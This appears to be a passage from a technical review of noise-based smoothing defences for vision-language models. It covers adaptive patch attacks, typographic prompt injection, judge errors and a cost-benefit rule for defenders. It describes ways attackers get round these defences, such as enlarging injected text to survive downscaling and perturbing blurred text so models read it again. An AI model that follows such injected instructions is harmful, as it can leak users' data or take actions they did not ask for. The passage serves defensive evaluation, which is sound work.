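The attack may also have been weaker than it sounds. The paper doesn't state how many masks the attacker averaged over at each step, but the running time suggests very few. An ordinary attack takes about half an hour, so ten masks per step should take about five hours. The attacker also optimised against a slightly different defence, using masks that covered only the patch, while SmoothVLM masks the whole image.

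Sun and colleagues argue that EOT would make the VAE attack's optimisation intractable by multiplying the computation at least tenfold. But five hours on one processor is practical for an attacker who can reuse the image. Athalye and colleagues argue more generally that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Are token sequences harder to attack than labels?

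Sun and colleagues also suggest why EOT might be less effective against VLMs than against classifiers. A classifier produces one label in a single pass, whereas a VLM writes one token after another, so the attacker has to control a whole sequence rather than change one output. In JIP, the attacker instead has to bring 576 embeddings close to their targets at once.

This argument is somewhat persuasive when the attacker wants the model to output an exact text. If a patch has a 95% chance of producing each token of a 20-token sentence on a masked copy, independently of the others, it produces the whole sentence only 36% of the time.

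In practice, an answer's tokens depend on one another. The opening usually determines the rest, which RESTA relies on and an attacker can exploit by targeting only the first few words. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer doesn't need to control the sequence. The EOT attack on SmoothShift was of this kind, and it lowered accuracy. Many useful outputs are also short, such as "yes", a robot command or a safety filter's "Safe". JIP optimises only the image encoder's output, which takes a single pass, much like an attack on a classifier.

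The strongest evidence against the argument comes from the same paper. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in the limitations section that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to norm-bounded attacks, because they found adaptive versions extremely hard to counter. Those attacks also have to make the model write a sequence of tokens, so they should have failed too if producing the sequence were the main obstacle.

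The patch's small area is a more likely obstacle. A norm-bounded perturbation directly affects all 576 embeddings, while a patch affects most of them only indirectly, when the encoder combines information from different parts of the image. If this is the reason, a larger patch should be harder to stop.

Other attacks remain untested. An attacker could average over more masks, restart the optimisation from different patterns, or aim for a broad type of wrong answer instead of one particular picture. Transferred attacks, which the attacker prepares on other models, are also untested. They don't use the defended model's gradients, so they may succeed where those gradients are too noisy to follow. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when transferred attacks succeed and gradient-based ones fail, because an attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it. The driving-scene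 patch of Guo and colleagues would be a good candidate for a transfer test.

### Attacks that noise leaves readable

In typographic prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into an image as legible text. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues describe on Cisco's blog how a company's IT assistant that reads employees' screens could encounter such instructions in a web banner, a dialogue box or a document preview, and then reveal data or open a page that the attacker controls.

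Noise does almost nothing against such text. For *Reading Between the Pixels*, the Cisco team rendered 1,000 adversarial prompts as black text on a white background and asked each model to follow the instructions in the image. The table gives the ASR at a font size of 20 pixels, with and without Gaussian noise, and for the same prompts sent as ordinary text:

| Model | Image | Image with noise | Ordinary text |
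|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.5% | 74.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.4% | 41.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 16.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 5.1% | 35.6% |

The differences due to noise are too small to mean much, because the font-size experiment in the same paper measured 48.2% for Qwen3-VL at 20 pixels without noise, nearly five points more than the figure in the table. The paper doesn't state the noise level, so stronger noise might have a larger effect. But the noise they used didn't move the image away from the text in meaning, and one of the embedding models the team used placed the noisy image slightly closer to the prompt than it placed the clean one.

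A vote would add little, because all ten noisy copies would contain the same legible sentence. The choice of model makes a far larger difference, with an ASR about twelve times as high on Mistral as on GPT-4o. The exact rates depend on the judge, which counted any useful harmful detail as a success, even when the answer also contained warnings.

Operations that make the text illegible do lower the ASR. Heavy blur reduced it from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude. At a font size of 6 pixels, the ASR was about 1% or less on GPT-4o and Claude, but 15% on Mistral and 24% on Qwen3-VL. However, on all four models the ASR levelled off once the letters reached roughly 10 to 12 pixels, so an attacker who knows that a service shrinks its images by half can mount an adaptive attack without any optimisation, by doubling the size of the letters.

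Attackers can also make illegible text readable to a model again. In a follow-up to *Reading Between the Pixels*, the Cisco team took 50 prompts whose degraded images had failed on both GPT-4o and Claude, and added small changes computed on open models. Claude's ASR rose from 0% to 28% on heavily blurred images, and GPT-4o's rose from 0% to 16% on rotated ones. Both rates started at 0% because the team chose prompts that had failed, so a few might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The team also added its changes after the blurring, whereas a defender would blur the image last, which might remove them.

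The same limit applies to harmful pictures. JIP tunes an innocent-looking image to have the embedding of a bomb or a gun, but an attacker can also upload an ordinary photograph of one. Noise should change that photograph's embedding about as little as any other photograph's, because it hasn't been finely tuned. Whether the model then helps the attacker depends on its safety training.

Smoothing the image doesn't change a harmful request in the user's text, so every copy still contains that request. The last column of the table involves no image, and the ASR there is between 36% and 85%. Smoothing can remove the increase in ASR that an optimised image causes, but it can't make a model refuse a request that it would grant with a clean image.

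Jain and colleagues trace prompt injection to the same ability that makes these models useful, which is following instructions. A document assistant has to read the words in an image, so a defence has to distinguish the user's instructions from those that merely appear on the page. Random changes to pixels give it no information about who wrote the words.

### What an adaptive test has to report

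A low ASR under an adaptive attack means little unless the tester states how hard the attacker tried. The tester should first report what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues list the model's architecture and weights, its training method and data, the randomness, and whether the attacker can send queries. They gave their attacker the distribution of the random changes but not the draws, which is the natural choice for smoothing too. The attacker should also know the number of copies and how the defence combines the answers. If a gate decides when the defence runs, the attack should try to avoid triggering the gate.

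The attacker's access can change the result completely. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* measured this for a second model that checks the first model's answers. It is not a smoothing defence, but the comparison is unusually detailed. The figures show how often the checker gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one, averaged over 12 pairs of models, with 50% equal to chance:

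| Attacker's access to the checker | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|
| No attack | 65.5% |
| None: images prepared on the first model | 57.1% |
| Accept or reject decisions only | 60.1% |
| Confidence scores, 600 queries | 48.0% |
| Gradients | 28.7% |

A tester who tried only the transferred images would have concluded that the checker resisted attacks fairly well. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume an attacker without access to the model's internals, 16 assume full access and the rest assume partial or mixed access. Anyone can download LLaVA or Qwen, so full access is the realistic assumption for a service built on such a model.

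The tester also has to show that the attack works properly. In one of the 12 pairs, even the attack with gradients lowered the figure only from 75.4% to 74.4%. The attacker had computed those gradients through image processing that didn't quite match the checker's own, so the small drop may not mean the checker is robust. The simplest check Athalye and colleagues suggest for such problems is to increase the attack budget, because an attacker with no limit on changes to the image should always succeed. For SmoothVLM, a tester could enlarge the patch until it covers the whole image. If the ASR stayed low even then, the attack would be faulty.

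The amount of computation also matters, including the number of steps, random samples per step and restarts. Testing a single value of K is not enough. Chen and colleagues tried several, and so could see that extra samples made the attack stronger. A tester should keep adding samples until the attack stops getting stronger, or state that they ran out of resources.

If the tester runs several attacks, an image should count as a success if any of them succeeds on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30% of the images, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60%. The test should also use enough images, since no successes on 20 images is compatible with a true ASR of up to 14%. The attack on the hybrid certificate used only 20 images.

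Finally, the tester has to say what counts as a success when the defence gives different answers to the same image. The table shows how much the rule matters if every query has the same independent chance of success:

| Chance per query | At least one success in 20 queries | Ten successes out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |

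The right rule for counting an attack as successful depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants a single harmful answer from a chatbot can resubmit the image until it works, so one success in 20 queries should count. Someone who wants a car to misread a sign may have only one chance, or may have to fool the car in several frames in a row. Chen and colleagues kept the same random settings for each image throughout their main test, so their results don't include what an attacker could gain by resubmitting an image.

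Submitting the same image repeatedly helps an attacker only if the image's success varies between random draws. If an attack success rate of 5% means that one image in 20 always works and the others never do, resubmitting a failed image is pointless. The attacker would instead prepare 20 different images, with about a 64% chance that at least one works.

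## Judging whether the protection is worth its price

A defender choosing a noise level has to weigh the attacks the noise stops against the ordinary questions it makes the model get wrong. Tests can measure how much each level lowers the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. The best choice also depends on the service, because attacks are more frequent and do more damage on some services than on others.

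### Plotting the settings

A tester can compare settings by plotting clean accuracy against ASR, with one point for each noise level and one for the undefended model. Every point must use the same model, attack, test questions, judge and number of copies. The tester can discard any setting that has both a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than another.

Published noise sweeps don't always allow such a plot. Su and colleagues varied SmoothGuard's noise from 0.05 to 0.50, but they measured accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL and ASR apparently on LLaVA-1.5, so the two curves can't be paired.

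Malik and colleagues provide suitable figures for CLIP, all for the same eight datasets and the same attack of 4/255. They report accuracy under attack instead of ASR, so higher is better in both columns. The number after AOM is again the distance it moves the image's embedding. R-TPT adjusts the text prompt for each image and combines predictions from several altered views of it. The last row adds a gated counterattack to a similar method, TPT. The final column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of images that must be attacked before the defence produces more correct answers than no defence.

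| Setting | Clean images | Attacked images | Mean | Better than no defence above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 0.01% | 38.1% | |
| AOM, 1.0 | 63.0% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 18% attacked |
| AOM, 1.2 | 58.6% | 71.5% | 65.1% | 20% attacked |
| AOM, 1.4 | 55.2% | 73.9% | 64.6% | 22% attacked |
| R-TPT | 75.7% | 61.9% | 68.8% | 0.6% attacked |
| TPT with gated counterattack | 74.1% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 2.7% attacked |

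AOM at 1.0 is worse than R-TPT in both columns, and AOM at 1.2 is worse than the gated method in both, so a defender can drop them. AOM at 1.4 remains an option because it has the highest accuracy under attack, but it loses 19 points of clean accuracy and gains less than two points of protection. The methods also differ in computing time, and including that in the comparison would need a third axis.

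The gated method leads by more than four points on the mean of clean and attacked accuracy, but this mean reflects a service's overall accuracy only if half of all images are attacked. If fewer than about 14% are attacked, R-TPT is more accurate than the gated method, and below 0.6% the undefended model is the most accurate.

The same check can rule out whole groups of defences. Xu and colleagues tested five ways of smoothing the text prompt on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On captions, all five scored slightly below the undefended model on both clean and attacked images. Two other defences passed. PDA scored 0.860 on clean images and 0.774 under attack, while the adversarially trained encoder FARE scored 0.835 and 0.806. FARE has the higher average score only if more than about 44% of images are attacked.

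### Why one plot cannot hold several papers

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SmoothGuard lowered the attack success rate from 41.4% to 23.5%, and RESTA lowered it from 50.1% to 25.9%. RESTA's slightly larger reduction is weak evidence that it is the better defence, because the two tests had little in common except the model. SmoothGuard was tested against a single optimised image and RESTA against a large mixture of jailbreaks. Different versions of Llama Guard judged the responses. One paper measured clean accuracy with questions about objects and the other with science questions. SmoothVLM's figures are even harder to compare, because its main test used only images that had already fooled the model.

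Even the definition of ASR varies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two text jailbreaks on Llama 2, in which one had an ASR of 89% and the other 31%. The first attack had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to succeed, while the second had one try. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature, which makes the answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

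The result also depends on which requests are tested. The 160 supposedly harmful requests in this 50-attempt test came from an earlier benchmark, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that they included questions such as how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Answering that question doesn't mean a model has been jailbroken, and no defence should prevent it.

### The decision rule

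Let π be the share of requests that are attacks, H the harm of a successful attack and C the cost of a wrong answer to an ordinary question. The defence lowers the ASR by ΔASR and clean accuracy by ΔAcc. It also adds a computing cost k to every request. An average request then gains π·ΔASR·H in avoided harm and loses (1 − π)·ΔAcc·C in wrong answers, so the defence is worthwhile if

$$\pi\cdot\Delta\mathrm{ASR}\cdot H \;>\; (1-\pi)\cdot\Delta\mathrm{Acc}\cdot C + k$$

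RESTA adds noise to a model's embeddings and votes on its tokens. On Gemma-3-4B, it lowered the attack success rate from 56.31% to 28.51%, but also lowered accuracy on science questions from 71.42% to 69.32%. If a service with the same rates received 10,000 requests, 10 of them attacks, RESTA would stop about 2.8 attacks (10 × 0.278) and cause about 210 extra wrong answers (9,990 × 0.021). For RESTA to be worth using, a successful attack must therefore do more than 75 times as much harm as a wrong answer, even before counting the extra computation.

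That figure depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Share of attacks π | Attacks stopped per 10,000 requests | Extra wrong answers | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.28 | 210 | 755 C |
| 0.1% | 2.8 | 210 | 75 C |
| 1% | 28 | 208 | 7.5 C |
| 10% | 278 | 189 | 0.7 C |

Most services probably don't know π, the frequency of attacks, to within a factor of ten. A defender can still use the rule in reverse, by asking whether attacks could plausibly be frequent enough to justify the extra wrong answers. A defender who thinks an attack is 20 times as bad as a wrong answer would need π above about 0.4%.

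The extra computation alone can decide whether a defence is worth using. SmoothGuard generates nine extra answers per request. If one request in a thousand is an attack, that makes about 50,000 extra answers for each attack stopped on LLaVA-1.5. SmoothGuard roughly halves the attack success rate on both models, but on Qwen2.5-VL the fall is only from 3.45% to 1.83%, so each stopped attack takes about 560,000 extra answers. The computation per stopped attack depends on the fall in percentage points, which can only be small when a model already resists most attacks.

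The rule counts every failed attack as a full success. This is reasonable for a jailbreak, where the attacker is the user and nobody else needs the answer. But if an outsider has tampered with an innocent user's picture, the user still needs a correct answer, so the benefit of a defence that replaces the attacker's text with nonsense is only H − C.

### Attackers who try again

An attacker who fails can send the same image again. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. At least one of K attempts then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With ten attackers and 9,990 ordinary requests, and H now standing for the harm done by an attacker who succeeds at least once, RESTA's figures give:

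| Attempts per attacker | Success without RESTA | Success with RESTA | Attackers stopped | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 28.5% | 2.8 | 75 C |
| 2 | 80.9% | 48.9% | 3.2 | 66 C |
| 5 | 98.4% | 81.3% | 1.7 | 123 C |
| 10 | 99.97% | 96.5% | 0.35 | 606 C |

The defence is slightly more valuable when attackers get a second attempt, because the extra attempt helps them more against the undefended model than against the defended one. By the tenth attempt, nearly all attackers succeed with or without the defence.

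Smoothing compares less well if the undefended model always gives the same answer to the same input. Repeating a failed attack on that model achieves nothing, so the ASR stays at 56.3%. The smoothed model draws new noise each time, so at least one of three attempts would succeed 63.5% of the time. The figures for repeated attempts on the smoothed model assume that every image has the same chance of success on every draw, which a tester can check only by resubmitting each image many times.

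*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of repeated sampling on the text-only model Llama 2-7B. The model received 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak and no added noise, and ran at the default randomness of a common software package. According to a judge that scored answers against written criteria, none of the requests succeeded with a single response. After 100 responses to each request, 25 had succeeded at least once.

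### How many test images are enough

A defence that stops all 300 test attacks may still have a true ASR of about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% at p = 1%. For 15 successes out of 300, the plausible range for the true ASR is roughly 3% to 8%. A second defence with 9 successes on a different 300 images has a measured ASR of 3%, two points lower, but the uncertainty in that difference is about three points either way. Testing both defences on the same images helps, because the tester can then compare them only on the images where their results differ.

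Losses of clean accuracy are usually small, so measuring them takes more data. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 98 multiple-choice questions and treated any loss below about two points as too small to measure. RESTA's loss on Gemma was 2.1 points, close to that threshold. If that figure were uncertain by one point either way, the harm needed to justify RESTA at π = 0.1% could be anywhere from about 40 C to 111 C.

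Measuring a loss in accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 16,000 questions per setting if the defended and undefended models answer different questions and both score around 70%. About 4,000 are enough if both models answer the same questions and exactly one model is right on 10% of them.

### The judge can change the result

Using more test images doesn't correct a judge that misclassifies answers. Nguyen and colleagues gave three judges the answers to attacks that translate harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Across 150 cases on three text-only models, the ASR was 96.0% with a search for typical refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a judge that used written criteria. Many answers were neither refusals nor harmful. In one set of 50 answers that the researchers read themselves, 31 only translated the request back into English.

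No judge was always the strictest. For an attack that wraps requests in nested science-fiction stories, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the judge with written criteria.

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on 330 answers, 73 of which people had marked as successful jailbreaks. The published rates for the JailbreakBench judge imply that it flagged 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its ASR of about 26% was close to the human figure of 22% only because the wrong flags partly offset the misses.

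To see how such errors affect a test of smoothing, let a be the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises and b the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

$$\text{measured ASR}=a\cdot\text{true ASR}+b\,(1-\text{true ASR})$$

If a judge flags 90% of successful attacks (a = 0.9) and 10% of failed ones (b = 0.1), a fall in the true ASR from 50% to 25% is measured as a fall from 50% to 30%, so the measured benefit is a fifth too small. A perfect defence would still have a measured ASR of 10%. Even JADES, the best judge in Mu's comparison, wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks on a second dataset. Such errors accumulate when a test allows retries. If they were independent, 20 failed attempts at that rate would produce at least one false success 70% of the time.

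This calculation assumes that a and b are the same with and without the defence. Smoothing may change them, because noisy images can produce vague or confused answers that the judge scores differently. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. An evaluator could mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a defence.

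Replacing an old judge with a newer one may not solve the problem. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent safety judges differed by about 30% in their ASR for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. In the survey *SoK* (2026), a judge made of several cooperating models came within 0.34% of the human-judged ASR, while LlamaGuard was off by 8.33% but ran 47 times as fast. A practical compromise is to use the fast judge for everything and have people label a few hundred answers, half from the defended model and half from the undefended one, to estimate a and b for each model.

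### Three services

An assistant that describes users' photographs is the best case for smoothing, since captions of ordinary scenes survive noise well and a slightly vaguer description does little harm. If clean accuracy hardly falls, the decision depends on how much computation smoothing requires and how long users wait for the first word. The service would have to measure both on its own photographs, including difficult ones. Someone who can't see the picture may ask about the label on a medicine bottle, and a wrong answer to that does far more harm than a missing detail in a beach scene. The service should also measure context recovery, because these users have no way to notice a false description.

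A document reader has much less to gain from smoothing. The most likely attack is a legible instruction on the page, and in *Reading Between the Pixels*, Gaussian noise changed the ASR of such attacks by less than two points on all four models. With ΔASR near zero, no realistic value of H justifies the extra errors. Those errors can also cost money, since a misread digit in an invoice can go unnoticed until someone has paid it. The service should measure errors separately for amounts, dates and account numbers, at the resolution its users upload, and test legible instructions separately from optimised perturbations.

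If noise appears to lower the ASR for legible text, the tester needs to know whether the model could still read that text. *MMJailBench* (2026) reports one ASR for all inputs and another for only those the model understood, which excludes text-recognition failures and irrelevant replies. A defence that lowers only the first figure has made the page harder to read, and the model will probably read the customer's own text less accurately too.

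For an agent that clicks buttons and fills in forms based on screenshots, H can be very large because a single wrong action may send money or private files. Its actions are also easier to vote on than paragraphs of text. But small losses accumulate over a task. If smoothing causes extra errors in 2% of steps and the agent can't recover from them, about a third of 20-step tasks will fail for that reason. Running ten copies at every step also increases the number of model calls from 20 to 200.

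The experiments on smoothing described above used questions, captions, labels and single robot commands, so they provide little evidence about long tasks on a computer screen. A useful test would measure how many tasks an agent completes and how accurately it clicks on small targets. It would count an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's action at any step, which the tester can check in the logs without a judge model. The attacks should include both optimised images and ordinary text in web pages and pop-up windows, because smoothing is likely to help only against the optimised images.

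The value of π also varies within the task. A page on the open web is more likely to contain an attack than the company's own payroll screen, so the defender could smooth only the screenshots that show outside content. Asking the user to confirm each payment would reduce H directly, and if the agent already does that, smoothing has less harm left to prevent.
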